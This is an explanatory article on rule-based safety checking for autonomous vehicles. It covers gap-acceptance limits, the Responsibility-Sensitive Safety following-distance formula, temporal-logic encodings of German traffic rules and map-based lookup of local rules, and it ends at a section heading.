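# Rule-Based Safety for Autonomous Vehicles: Nominal Behaviour, Deviation and Uncertainty

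## Judging danger by departures from expected driving

Rule-based safety is a family of methods for detecting danger on the road. Engineers write down how a vehicle should drive in given circumstances, and software compares actual or planned driving with that description and treats any difference as a sign of danger. Researchers built early systems to warn human drivers, and developers of automated vehicles now use the same idea to check their own vehicles' planned actions. The main alternative is to predict where every vehicle will go and check for collisions.

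A driver on a side road is waiting to turn left onto a main road where traffic keeps to the right. The next car on the main road is three seconds away. The driver pulls out anyway, and the two cars miss each other only because the approaching driver brakes in time. The approaching driver will call the turn dangerous, with good reason. The US National Academies' *Human Factors Guidelines for Road Systems* (2025) give 7.5 seconds as the time gap for a passenger car making this turn, based on measurements of the gap drivers accept half of the time. In the study behind that figure, when drivers turned into gaps of less than ten seconds, the approaching vehicles lost a median of 31% of their speed, and some lost as much as 80%.

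### Two ideas of risk

*A survey on motion prediction and risk assessment for intelligent vehicles* (Lefèvre, Vasquez and Laugier, 2014) uses a near miss of this sort to distinguish two ideas of risk. On the collision view, a system predicts the future paths of everything in the scene and checks each pair for a crash. The output may be a yes or no, a probability, or the number of seconds until impact (the time-to-collision).

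On the other view, a vehicle is dangerous when it behaves differently from what people on the road expect. *Nominal behaviour* is how a vehicle should drive in a given context when nothing is wrong. The *context* is the facts that determine which rules apply, such as road layout, signs, signals, weather and nearby road users. A *deviation* is a difference between observed or planned driving and nominal behaviour. The car on the side road deviates as soon as it moves off, whatever happens next.

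Collision prediction might catch the three-second turn. A system that assumes the approaching car will hold its speed may well predict a crash, while one that assumes the driver will brake will not. If the gap is slightly longer, so that the turning car just gets clear, neither system finds anything wrong, although the approaching driver is still frightened. Lefèvre and colleagues count that fright as part of the risk, extending the concept to the emotional strain that unexpected manoeuvres cause, although their survey begins by describing risk as the likelihood and severity of damage. A less contentious reason to treat departures from expected driving as dangerous is that a driver who habitually pulls out into three-second gaps will eventually meet somebody who is looking at a phone. The deviation is therefore evidence about future harm even when nothing happens.

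The second attraction was that checking a rule can take as little computation as comparing a measured gap with a required one. The simplest motion models apply only the laws of physics, and Lefèvre and colleagues judge them good for less than a second ahead, because they cannot anticipate a driver slowing for a turn. Models that estimate each driver's intended manoeuvre look further ahead but treat the vehicles as independent of one another. The most complete models let vehicles influence one another, so the number of possibilities grows very fast. Ten vehicles with three possible manoeuvres each make 59,049 joint combinations, without counting differences in how quickly or smoothly drivers carry them out. Lefèvre and colleagues concluded in their survey that computing all the potential trajectories this way was too slow for real-time use. Assuming independence reduces the computation, but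 according to *Intention-Aware Risk Estimation for General Traffic Situations, and Application to Intersection Safety* (Lefèvre, Laugier and Ibañez-Guzmán, 2013), it also leads to misread situations and overestimated risk.

That argument is weaker now because it was based on the models and computers of 2014. The existing safety monitors listed in *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) include some that check a planned path against the predicted motion of surrounding vehicles while the car is driving. Another argument for watching behaviour holds up better. *Evaluating Risk at Road Intersections by Detecting Conflicting Intentions* (Lefèvre, Laugier and Ibañez-Guzmán, 2012) cites accident statistics that attribute 89% of junction accidents to driver error. If most crashes start with a driver's mistake, it makes sense to look for mistakes directly.

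### The rule-based version and the objection to it

A system can detect deviations by learning typical driving from recordings and flagging improbable behaviour, or by estimating what each driver intends and comparing that with what the traffic rules require, as Lefèvre's own model does. In the oldest and simplest method, engineers write rules by hand that describe nominal behaviour in each context, and the system treats any deviation as a danger. Some of the rules in the 2014 survey are simple, such as an acceptable speed on the approach to a junction. Others account for the weather, the type of location or the driver's fatigue.

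Treating any deviation from expected driving as dangerous is a strong assumption. Wörmann, Bogdoll and colleagues (2022) point out in *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* that a vehicle may sometimes have to break a rule to protect human life. Lefèvre and colleagues instead object in their survey that rule-based systems cannot represent uncertainty, whether in the data or in the model, and they call this an established limitation.

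The objection takes up a single sentence of the survey, with no example, experiment or citation. The 2012 report from Inria, the French computing research institute, makes an earlier version of it and adds that rules cannot reason about such things as a driver's intention. The 2013 Inria report drops that point and instead adds that ignoring uncertainty "results in instabilities in the output". The survey, published a year later, includes neither addition, and *Don't Get Yourself into Trouble! Risk-aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) repeats the survey's wording almost exactly. The objection therefore has less support than the word "established" might suggest, and both Inria reports use it to motivate a probabilistic method of their own. It may still be correct, but it needs spelling out before anyone can test it, beginning with the two kinds of uncertainty.

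*Data uncertainty* is doubt about the inputs to a rule. Suppose a system watches a vehicle turn left into a gap of eight seconds. The National Academies' figure is 7.5 seconds for a car and 9.5 seconds for a single-unit truck, so a car would pass and a truck would fail. The vehicle is a large van, and the camera software is 55% confident that it is a truck. In a typical design, as Wörmann and colleagues describe it, the object detector passes on a box and a class score, but the doubt does not carry over properly into the stage that predicts motion. A rule that receives only the label "truck" cannot take that doubt into account. In the next camera frame the confidence may slip to 49%, which changes the label to "car" and stops the alarm, although nothing on the road has changed. This is one plausible explanation for the instability in the 2013 report.

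*Model uncertainty* is doubt about the rules themselves, which may leave out a context, set a limit in the wrong place or assume something false about drivers. It can remain even when the measurements are perfect. Suppose a car turns left into a gap of exactly seven seconds. The gap is too short by the 7.5-second figure, but normal by the figure in a 2022 paper by Li, Hao and colleagues. *Analyzing Intersection Gap Acceptance Behavior with Naturalistic Driving Data* covers 1,170 accepted and rejected gaps at 60 T-junctions in Washington state and North Carolina, recorded from inside ordinary people's cars, and reports that drivers turning left were as likely to take a 6.2-second gap as to refuse it. No single figure is right for every driver and situation. Older drivers want about a second more than younger ones, according to the National Academies, and Li and colleagues found drivers more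 willing to accept a given gap once they had waited longer than nine seconds, and less willing in bad weather.

The two kinds need different remedies. A better camera would resolve the question about the van but would not help with the seven-second gap.

Whether the objection holds also depends on what "rule-based system" means. If it means a system that applies a fixed limit to the best available estimate and returns a yes-or-no verdict, the objection is correct almost by definition, because nothing in such a system represents uncertainty. If it means any system that uses explicit rules, the authors' own model in the 2013 report counts against the objection. That model keeps right-of-way rules but replaces the fixed gap limit with a probability that the gap is too short.

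### Other drivers and the vehicle's own plans

The objection arose when early systems watched human drivers, and people now apply it in another setting. In *Vehicle to Vehicle communications applied to Road Intersection Safety, Field Results*, which the survey cites for simple speed rules, Ibañez-Guzmán, Lefèvre and colleagues (2010) equipped cars to share information by radio to make drivers more aware of their surroundings. Their case study was an emergency vehicle taking priority at a junction. In *Determining high safety risk scenarios by applying context information*, Worrall, Orchansky and colleagues (2010) examined whether rules of safe operation could be used to measure danger among mining vehicles. They assumed that operators do not take big risks on purpose, and that weather, fatigue, blocked views or boredom hide the risk from them.

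Much recent work checks the *ego vehicle*, the vehicle that carries the system. An automated vehicle plans its path a few seconds ahead, so a *rule monitor*, software that checks driving against a set of rules in real time and reports violations, can inspect the plan before the vehicle carries it out. Some monitors use Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal driving rules from the company Mobileye built around minimum safe distances. Others check properties that engineers have written for the scene as a whole, or hand control to a simpler backup controller when a plan looks hazardous. The check can also happen during planning. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) describes a planner that looks up the traffic rules for the current scene and excludes manoeuvres that would break them, such as changing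 lanes to overtake in a no-passing zone.

The 2013 report proposed both uses: warning every driver in the area about a hazardous vehicle, and rating the risk of each manoeuvre open to the ego vehicle. *Behavior Identification and Prediction for a Probabilistic Risk Framework* (2019) makes a similar distinction. When another road user is at fault, the system has to work out whether a collision is still avoidable and, if not, how to limit the damage. When nobody has broken a rule, its main job in the short term is to help the ego vehicle keep to the rules.

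People often confuse monitoring other drivers with checking the vehicle's own plan, but the differences matter to the objection. A system that monitors another driver has to guess what the driver will do from the car's position and speed. A system that checks its own vehicle already has the plan as a list of positions and times, which removes a large source of data uncertainty. It is still uncertain about other road users, and most of the important rules (keep your distance, give way) involve them. The ego vehicle can replace its own bad plan, but it can only respond to another driver's by warning, braking or getting out of the way.

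The statistic about driver error does not transfer to automated vehicles either, because it counts mistakes by people, and a planning program makes mistakes of its own. A deviation in the program's plan might be a software fault or a sensible swerve around a fallen branch. *Don't Get Yourself into Trouble!* repeats the survey's sentence in a discussion of automated vehicles, but the sentence criticised early warning systems, and nobody has yet shown how well that criticism applies to automated vehicles.

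### From context to response

Whichever vehicle it watches, a rule-based system goes through the same steps:

context → applicable rule → limit → deviation → alarm → response

At the side road, the context is a give-way line, a dry road, a passenger car wanting to turn left and another car approaching with priority. The applicable rule is that the turning driver must yield. The limit is harder to find, because French law, which the 2013 report takes as its example, requires the driver to yield and make sure there is no danger before entering but gives no formula for a sufficient gap. The number has to come from elsewhere, and 7.5 seconds is used here for illustration. The driver took a gap of three seconds, so the deviation is a shortfall of 4.5 seconds.

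Before raising an alarm, the system must also judge whether the shortfall is large enough to matter, for example 4.5 seconds rather than 0.2. About half of drivers would accept a gap of 7.5 seconds, so an alarm for every shorter gap would go off at many ordinary turns, and drivers would soon ignore it or switch it off. The system's response then depends on whose car is turning. If another driver is turning, the system can warn the approaching driver or apply the brakes. If the ego vehicle is planning the turn, it stays behind the line and waits.

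Data uncertainty enters when the system reads the context and measures the gap, and model uncertainty comes from the choice of rule and limit. Errors in the early steps are harder to notice because the later steps still work normally. If the map lacks the give-way line and the cameras also miss it, the system does not identify a duty to yield, so it has no limit to compare with the gap and flags no danger, however short the gap is.

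## How a driving rule is written

A usable driving rule has four parts: a condition for when it applies, a required behaviour, a numerical limit that separates compliance from violation, and a list of exceptions. Traffic law usually supplies the first two and some of the exceptions. Engineers have to supply most of the numbers, and their choices can turn one legal duty into very different rules.

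### Speed on the approach to a junction

One of the simplest rules is a speed limit for approaching a junction. The system in *Vehicle to Vehicle communications applied to Road Intersection Safety, Field Results* combined its radio messages with localisation and a model of the car's surroundings. A speed rule needs at least the localisation and the model, because the right speed depends on the distance to the junction.

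Suppose an engineer wants any driver approaching a give-way line to be able to stop at it. The driver gets one second to react and then brakes moderately, at 4 m/s². A car travelling at v m/s covers v metres during the reaction and v²/8 metres during the braking. At 12 m/s (43 km/h) it needs 12 + 18 = 30 metres to stop, so 12 m/s is the limit for a car 30 metres from the line. At 10 metres the limit drops to 5.8 m/s (21 km/h).

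An engineer could replace the calculation with a single speed limit, such as 40 km/h anywhere within 30 metres of the line. This heuristic is easier to write and explain, and it needs only a rough estimate of the car's position. But it fails close to the line, because under the same assumptions a car travelling at 40 km/h needs more than 26 metres to stop. A driver 10 metres away can obey the limit and still be certain to cross the line.

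Either version needs exceptions. A give-way line obliges drivers to yield, but a driver who can see that the main road is empty does not need to, and an ambulance on a call may take priority. Without these exceptions, the system would report both drivers as dangerous.

A rule can also combine several limits. *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, 2020) gives a speed rule for German motorways with four limits: the posted limit, the legal maximum for the type of vehicle, the highest speed from which the car can stop within the distance it can see, and the highest speed from which it can slow down for a lower limit ahead without braking abruptly. The car has to respect all four, so the lowest applies.

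### A minimum following distance

Unlike a junction-speed rule, which can involve just one car and a painted line, a following-distance rule has to allow for another driver, who may brake without warning. The best-known attempt to write such a rule precisely is in RSS, Mobileye's set of formal driving rules.

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) starts from the duty of care, a principle of tort law under which people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Courts decide what counts as reasonable case by case. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is Mobileye's mathematical interpretation of reasonable care. It rests on five informal rules: do not hit someone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not take right of way that other drivers have not given, be careful where you cannot see far, and avoid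 an accident whenever you can do so without causing another.

The first of these becomes a distance. One car follows another in a single lane, both moving forwards. The gap between the rear car's front bumper and the front car's rear bumper must be at least

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

or zero, if the sum comes out negative. The formula describes an emergency in which the front car, moving at v_f, suddenly brakes as hard as it ever will, at b_max. The rear car, moving at v_r, takes a response time of ρ seconds to react. In that time it covers v_r·ρ metres at its present speed. In the worst case it also happens to be accelerating at the rate a, which adds ½·a·ρ² metres and raises its speed to v_r + ρ·a. The third term is the distance it then needs to stop if it brakes at only b_min. The last term is the distance the front car covers before it stops, which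 the rear car can use as well, so the formula subtracts it.

For example, two cars are travelling one behind the other at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a response time of one second, a = 2, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8 m/s². The rear car covers 20 metres while reacting and another 1 metre by accelerating. It is then travelling at 22 m/s and needs 22²/8 = 60.5 metres to stop. The front car stops in 20²/16 = 25 metres. The minimum gap is 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres.

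Many drivers learn to keep two seconds behind the car in front, which at this speed gives 40 metres. The difference between the two rules depends strongly on speed:

| Speed of both cars | RSS minimum gap | Two-second gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 22.75 m | 20 m |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 56.5 m | 40 m |
| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 102.75 m | 60 m |

A two-second gap grows in proportion to speed, while stopping distance grows with the square of speed. A driver who keeps a two-second gap at 20 m/s is not necessarily reckless, because those 40 metres are too short only if the car in front makes a full emergency stop while the follower accelerates for a whole second and then brakes gently. A follower who braked at 5.5 m/s² instead of 4 would stop just in time. Response time matters as much. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022), an introduction to the model for logicians and software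 researchers, gives a response time of 0.3 seconds alongside the same three acceleration figures. An automated car with that response time would need a gap of about 34 metres, less than the two-second gap.

The floor at zero matters when the front car is much faster. If the rear car is doing 10 m/s and the front car 30 m/s, the sum is −27.25 metres, which only means the front car is pulling away. The formula treats the speeds and the gap as exact, although sensors measure them with some error.

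### The proper response and the argument that nobody crashes

A driver needs to know the minimum gap and what to do when the gap gets too short. Hasuo therefore describes an RSS rule as a condition that a computer can check from the current positions and speeds, paired with a "proper response" to carry out when the condition is about to fail.

In the single-lane case, the response begins when the gap drops below d. For the next ρ seconds, the rear car may do anything except accelerate harder than a. After that, it must brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Once stopped, it may not set off while the gap is still too short. The front car must not brake harder than b_max.

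Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a rear car that responds in this way never hits the car in front. The proof first deals with a single emergency. Because the rear car brakes less hard than the front car, the front car is slower from the moment their speeds are equal, and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end. The formula for d comes from requiring some gap to remain at the end. Hasuo points out that the proof depends on b_min being smaller than b_max. If the rear car could brake harder than the front car, the two might come closest while both were still moving, and checking the gap only at the start and the end could miss a crash.

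The rest of the proof extends this to a whole drive. Suppose the rear car sets off with a safe gap. There can be no crash while the gap stays safe. If the gap becomes unsafe, at the first moment it does so it is still just long enough for the proper response to work. The response ends with a safe gap or with the car at a standstill, and the same argument applies from the next safe moment.

This reasoning assumes that the gap shrinks gradually. A car that cuts in ten metres ahead makes the gap unsafe at once, so RSS has a second set of safe distances for sideways movement. Two cars are in danger only when they are too close both lengthwise and sideways, and the required response depends on which distance became unsafe last. When a car drifts towards its neighbour's lane, the sideways distance became unsafe last, and the drifting car has to stop drifting. If it keeps drifting, the fifth informal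 rule requires the neighbour to brake or swerve if it can do so without breaking its duties to anyone else.

RSS checks each pair of cars separately. Every neighbour sets a maximum for the ego vehicle's acceleration, and the lowest maximum applies. Ten neighbours need only ten checks, which avoids the growth in combinations that slows joint prediction. This depends on how the duties are worded. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider adding a duty for the front car to speed up when another car approaches fast from behind. The front car might then have to accelerate for the driver behind and brake for the driver ahead, and separate checks could no longer determine what it should do.

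The proof holds only if the front car never brakes harder than b_max or rolls backwards, and the rear car reacts within ρ seconds and achieves b_min, which it may not do on ice. Hasuo's example of a broken assumption is a front car that a comet brings to a sudden halt. A more ordinary example is a lorry that hits a stationary vehicle, because it can stop far more abruptly than any brakes would allow. Making b_max enormous would guard against this, but then the last term of the formula vanishes and the minimum gap at 20 m/s rises to 81.5 metres, as if every car ahead were standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject that because it would stop traffic flowing normally, and they want regulators to settle the values.

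The rules are meant to ensure that the car will not cause an accident, and that there would be no accidents if everyone followed the rules and assumptions. They cannot ensure that the car never crashes, because a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway cannot stop the cars beside it from steering into it.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, translated part of RSS into a logic of obligations and found, among other consequences, that a car can comply with RSS and still help cause a traffic accident. They conclude that the rules need further refinement.

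### What counts as reasonably foreseeable

The comet and the lorry raise a more general question about which kinds of behaviour a rule may ignore. The engineering association IEEE addressed this question in IEEE 2846, a standard it published in 2022. Hasuo singles out the work on this standard among efforts to promote RSS, but the standard applies to safety models for automated driving in general.

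For a set of common driving situations, IEEE 2846 lists the minimum assumptions developers must consider about the "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour of other road users. The assumptions concern physical quantities, such as how hard another car might brake or accelerate and how long its driver might take to respond. When an autonomous vehicle is following another car, for example, the developer has to allow for the car in front braking, up to some maximum, instead of assuming it will hold its speed.

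Foreseeable behaviour includes much that is unlikely on any given trip. Few drivers see the car in front make a full emergency stop in an ordinary week, but every driver should be ready for one. Drivers do not have to prepare for everything that is possible, such as a comet strike.

The standard specifies which assumptions a developer must make, but it does not set the maximum braking rate or establish whether the developer's choice is a good one. One developer might assume that cars ahead brake at 8 m/s² at most, and another 6 m/s², perhaps after studying different traffic. With the other figures unchanged, the RSS gap at 20 m/s would be 56.5 metres for the first and about 48 metres for the second.

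### From a German statute to a formula

RSS starts from a general duty of care. Other researchers start from the text of traffic law, and much of their work concerns the *Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung* (StVO), the German road traffic regulations. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, describe the StVO as Germany's concrete version of the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic and note that its rules are often fuzzy. Maierhofer and colleagues explain that the law leaves courts room for judgement because they have to decide cases with incomplete evidence. They argue that an automated vehicle can apply a more exact rule because it records the traffic around it.

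The rules are written in metric temporal logic. Temporal logic is a formal language for stating what must hold always, eventually or within a time limit, and the metric variety attaches time intervals to its operators. Many traffic rules involve timing, such as the rule that a car must stand still for three seconds before crossing a line, and ordinary logic has no convenient way to state them. The example below uses three operators. G means "at every moment", O with an interval means "at least once during that interval in the past", and P means "at the previous time step".

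Maierhofer and colleagues go from law to logic in four steps, and the rule about following distance shows each of them.

Writing a driving rule starts with collecting its legal sources. For the rule on following distance, § 4(1) of the StVO generally requires drivers to keep far enough behind the vehicle ahead to stop behind it even if it brakes suddenly. The Vienna Convention contains a similar duty. For other rules, the sources include court decisions and a standard legal commentary.

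In the second step, they restate the rule in ordinary language and add the cases that the statute leaves out. The ego vehicle must keep a safe distance from every vehicle ahead in its lane. If another vehicle cuts in and makes the distance too short, the ego vehicle has a fixed time from the start of the cut-in to restore a safe distance. This wording lets lawyers check the rule against the law without reading formal logic.

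Next they define the terms. Two vehicles are in the same lane if they occupy at least one lane in common. One is in front of the other if its rear bumper is further along the road than the other's front bumper. A vehicle is cutting in if it straddles more than one lane, shares a lane with the ego vehicle and points towards the ego vehicle's side. "Safe distance" is defined by the same type of formula as in RSS. Each term can now be tested as true or false at a given moment.

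Finally they combine the terms. In slightly simplified notation, with three seconds as the time to recover, the result is:

G ( same lane ∧ in front ∧ ¬O[0, 3 s] ( cutting in ∧ P ( ¬cutting in ) ) ⇒ safe distance )

The symbol ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and ⇒ means "if the left side holds, the right side must hold too". A vehicle has just started to cut in if it is cutting in now but was not one time step ago. The rule requires the ego vehicle to keep a safe distance, at every moment, from any vehicle ahead in the same lane, unless that vehicle started to cut in during the last three seconds. The first two terms are the context condition, the cut-in term is the exception, and "safe distance" combines the required behaviour with the numerical limit.

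Suppose that ten seconds into a drive, a van begins to cut in and leaves an unsafe gap. The formula holds from 10.0 to 13.0 seconds, whatever the gap. By 13.1 seconds the exception has lapsed, so the formula is false if the gap is still too short. Because G requires the formula to hold at every moment, the whole drive then counts as a violation, even if the driver restores a safe gap a second later.

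Under this exception, the formula would still hold if the ego vehicle hit the van at 11 seconds, because the three seconds would not have run out. The plain-language rule requires the driver to recover the distance, but the formula checks only whether the distance has been recovered by the end of the three seconds, so a separate rule has to forbid the collision.

The cut-in clause also makes up for a weakness in temporal logic, which describes what does happen, while a traffic rule describes what ought to happen. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas give the example that a car ought to change lanes. If "ought" meant the same as "always", every obligation would automatically be fulfilled, because whatever is always true is true now. A car that broke a rule would be a contradiction, and the logic could not be used to work out what the car should do next, which drivers regularly need to know. Maierhofer and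 colleagues wrote one duty of this kind by hand when they gave the ego vehicle three seconds to open up the gap again. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas use a logic with a separate operator for "ought", which can express what a driver should do once a first duty has failed.

### What the law left to the drafters

Neither the three seconds nor the distance comes from § 4(1). For their tests, Maierhofer and colleagues assume that the ego vehicle reacts in 0.3 seconds without accelerating, then brakes at 10 m/s², and that the vehicle ahead brakes at 10.5 m/s². With both cars at 20 m/s, the safe distance is 6 + 20 − 19 = 7 metres. RSS, with the figures used above, requires 56.5 metres in the same situation. Both formulas express the duty to be able to stop behind a car that brakes suddenly. The difference comes mainly from whether the following car may brake gently or must brake as hard as it can.

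Many drivers broke even the undemanding seven-metre limit. Maierhofer and colleagues applied their rules to more than 2,500 vehicles, nearly all from drone recordings of German motorways, each lasting several seconds. Only 63% kept the safe distance throughout. Under the same formula, a driver closing in on slower traffic needs more room, about 29 metres for a car at 35 m/s behind one at 30 m/s. About 78% kept to the speed rule, and 37% obeyed every rule in the test. All the vehicles obeyed the rules on stopping, reversing and forming an emergency lane, but the recordings contain no situation that would test those rules. That result shows that the formulas raise no false alarms in ordinary traffic, but not that they would detect a driver making a U-turn.

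Two years later, Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff (2022), in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, extended the method to junctions. Both sets of rules depend on figures that the researchers chose for their tests. Some of them are:

| Open question | Figure chosen |
|---|---|
| How soon must a driver restore the gap after a cut-in? | within 3 s |
| When is traffic a jam? | at least 3 vehicles ahead in the lane at 10 km/h or less |
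| How much faster than the lane to the left is "slightly" faster? | less than 20 km/h |
| When is braking abrupt? | harder than 2 m/s² |
| How wide must the road be for an emergency lane? | at least 7 m |
| How long must a car stand at a stop sign? | 3 s |
| How close to the stop line must it stand? | within 1 m |
| When is a car standing still? | at 0.01 m/s or less on motorways, 0.1 m/s or less at junctions |

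The last row shows how little the law constrains such choices. The same research group changed the threshold for standing still by a factor of ten from one set of rules to the next. In both papers the threshold allows for measurement error, and neither value has legal significance.

The choices made in formalising the stop sign rule affect who counts as breaking it. The German sign requires drivers to stop and give way but sets no minimum duration. The formula requires a driver who passes the line to have stood still for three seconds within a metre of it at some earlier point, so a driver who stopped for two seconds, looked both ways and drove on would break the rule. In recordings from two German junctions, about 90% of vehicles complied. The violators mostly rolled through slowly, and some stopped on the line or just past it. Maierhofer and colleagues acknowledge that the 90% figure overstates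 compliance, because most of the recorded vehicles never passed a stop sign, and a rule of the form "if this, then that" counts as satisfied whenever the "if" part is false.

A turning car breaks the rule for giving way if it makes a car with priority brake at 1 m/s² or more within 15 metres, or if it is still in the area where their paths cross less than a second before the other car arrives. It must also wait half a second after the other car has left that area. This is closer to the French and German laws, which are about danger to the driver with priority, than a fixed gap such as the 7.5 seconds in the American guidelines. However, part of the test depends on what happens next. A program that examines a recording can look one second ahead, but a rule monitor in a moving car has to predict that second. RSS avoids this problem by checking only present positions and speeds, but it has to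 assume the worst about what comes next.

Drafters can also set two limits instead of one. The *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms into Formal Representations* (2023) describe how researchers worked with a carmaker, a law firm and the software company BTC Embedded Systems to formalise 111 StVO rules for motorway driving. Because the rules contain vague terms, the team wrote each one twice, once to detect definite compliance and once to detect definite violation. For following distance at 20 m/s, such a pair might accept any gap above 56.5 metres and reject any gap below 7 metres, so a driver 40 metres behind would get neither verdict. This is a simple way to represent model uncertainty without probabilities, which weakens the 2014 survey's claim that rule-based systems cannot account for it. However, the pair does not show whether 40 metres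 is closer to safe or to dangerous, and drafters still have to choose both limits.

### Readable, checkable and traceable to law

Advocates of written rules claim three advantages for them, the first being that people can read them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want a model whose reasoning is open to inspection, because if an automated vehicle kills somebody, people will need to know why. The plain-language version of a German rule serves that purpose well, since a lawyer can dispute it line by line. The logical version is harder to read. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, call temporal logic intuitive to humans but also cite user studies that cast doubt on how well people can interpret it. In the cut-in rule, for example, a reader who overlooks the small P term will think that the three seconds begin when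 the cut-in ends, not when it starts, as they do. Halder and colleagues answer that in engineering practice experts write the formulas or derive them from data. That is true, but it leaves everyone else dependent on the experts' translation.

The case for checkable rules is stronger. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues compare checking rules with proving safety by mileage. Human drivers in the United States have a fatal accident about once in every million hours. To show that an automated car is a thousand times safer, a company would have to drive it about thirty billion miles, and then start again after any change to the planning software. A rule about following distance stays the same when the software changes, and a program can check the new version against it in a simulator or on the road. The check can also return a score, called robustness, for how far the car was from breaking the rule.

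Researchers can also check the rules themselves. Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues (2017), in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, first wrote German rules with abstract terms such as "safe distance", then replaced each term with an exact definition in Isabelle, a program that verifies every step of a proof. They generated their monitoring code from the formalised rules, which rules out a whole class of programming mistakes. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification of Timed Automata* (2022) separates the spatial part of each rule, such as a safe gap to move into, from the temporal part, and turns the rule into a timed automaton, a diagram of states and transitions with clocks attached. It proposes running the automata for different rules side by side to find conflicts. None of these checks can establish that a formula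 means what the legislature meant, so a lawyer still has to judge that.

A check covers only the rules that somebody has written. Hasuo notes that each RSS proof applies to a single kind of driving situation, and that the number of situations is huge. The formalised German junction rules leave out pedestrians, cyclists, buses and police officers directing traffic, and assume that the ego vehicle has an unobstructed view. Manas and colleagues call encoding a whole traffic code arduous, and observe that researchers tend to start with a subset such as motorway driving or basic junctions.

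Much of the work of writing a driving rule goes into its exceptions. Halder and colleagues give the example of a car stuck behind a broken-down vehicle that must leave its lane to get past. A drafter could add a clause for this case, and another that lets a car use the cycle lane to avoid a crash, but listing every combination of conflicting rules is often intractable. The usual alternative is to rank the rules, so that avoiding a collision takes priority over staying in the lane, and to let the planner break the least important rule by the smallest amount. A ranking is shorter than a list of exceptions, but it involves a moral and legal judgement that traffic codes rarely spell out.

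The third claim is that a written rule can be traced to the law. Maierhofer and colleagues print the relevant paragraph of the StVO beside each formula, so a manufacturer facing a liability claim could show where a rule came from. In their paper on junctions, they object that RSS has no legal basis because it does not derive from any national law. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues would presumably answer that the duty of care is law too. Both the duty of care and § 4(1) of the StVO can justify having a rule about following distance, but neither contains a figure that would justify 56.5 metres rather than 7.

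## Finding the applicable rules from maps and traffic law

A monitor can apply the stop-sign rule only if it knows that the car is approaching a stop sign. It can apply some other rules without such knowledge. *Behavior-Semantic Scenery Description (BSSD) of Road Networks for Automated Driving* (Lippert, Glatzki and Winner, 2022) calls these global rules, with avoiding collisions as the main example. Local rules exist only because of the signs, markings or layout of a particular place.

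To find the local rules, a system first works out which road and lane the car is in, usually by matching its position to a detailed map. It reads the lane type, signs, markings and priority from the map, then adds temporary conditions that the map cannot contain, such as the colour of a traffic light or a lane closure that morning. The system matches this description to provisions of traffic law and produces a list of obligations and prohibitions, which stays in force until the description changes.

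Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, cite a fatal crash in which a Xiaomi car did not comply with the rules for a work zone where barriers diverted traffic. They blame such failures mainly on the training of most driving models, which learn from recorded driving without explicitly encoding the law.

### Storing the rules in the map

The map framework Lanelet2 divides roads into short stretches of lane, called lanelets, within which the traffic rules do not change. It can link a lanelet to the sign or light that governs it. Lippert and colleagues object that Lanelet2 leaves gaps. For example, it lacks the information a car needs to overtake by driving in a lane against its intended direction.

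Their Behavior-Semantic Scenery Description fills these gaps by giving every stretch of road four attributes for each direction of travel. The speed attribute gives the maximum speed and any minimum. The boundary attribute records whether, and on what condition, a car may cross the start of the stretch and its left and right edges. The reservation attribute lists the road users who have priority there and where they may come from. The overtake attribute records whether overtaking is allowed.

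One example is a T-junction in Darmstadt, inside a 30 km/h zone. A car on the priority road turns right into a side road. On the part of the turn where pedestrians may be crossing the side road, the map leads to these rules:

| What the map contains | Rule for the turning car |
|---|---|
| 30 km/h zone | Drive at 30 km/h or less |
| The stretch is part of a turn at a junction | Enter only if there is room to drive through without stopping |
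| Pavements on both sides | Give way to pedestrians coming from either side |
| A neighbouring lane that pedestrians also have to cross | Give way to pedestrians already in that lane |
| Left and right edges marked "prohibited" | Do not cross either edge |
| Priority belongs to pedestrians | Leave the stretch as soon as possible |
| No ban on overtaking | Overtaking is allowed |

A fence keeps pedestrians off the earlier stretches of the turn, so the map contains no duty to give way to them there. The duty begins where the fence ends and lasts until the end of the turn. The global rules apply throughout, so the car must not hit somebody who climbs over the fence.

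The second example is a straight road in a 50 km/h zone with a pedestrian crossing. It has the same entry condition and duty to pedestrians as the junction, and only the speed, the edges and the overtaking rule differ. Developers could therefore use the same test for giving way in both places. A route planner could also use the attributes to avoid the right turn if a fault has left the car unable to yield to pedestrians.

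With this method, people interpret the law in advance and the car only looks up the result. This is fast and easy to inspect, but a mistake in the map affects every car that uses it. Lippert and colleagues have converted stretches of road in Darmstadt and Karlsruhe, and they acknowledge that this does not prove the description works everywhere. They also deliberately leave out visibility and slippery surfaces, so the 30 km/h in the table is a legal maximum that could be far too fast on ice.

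The map also stores the entry condition without the reason for it. It records "enter only if there is room" the same way whether the condition comes from a turn or a pedestrian crossing, so anyone who wants to dispute it has to go back to the statute to find its legal basis.

### Tracing a required stop to its legal source

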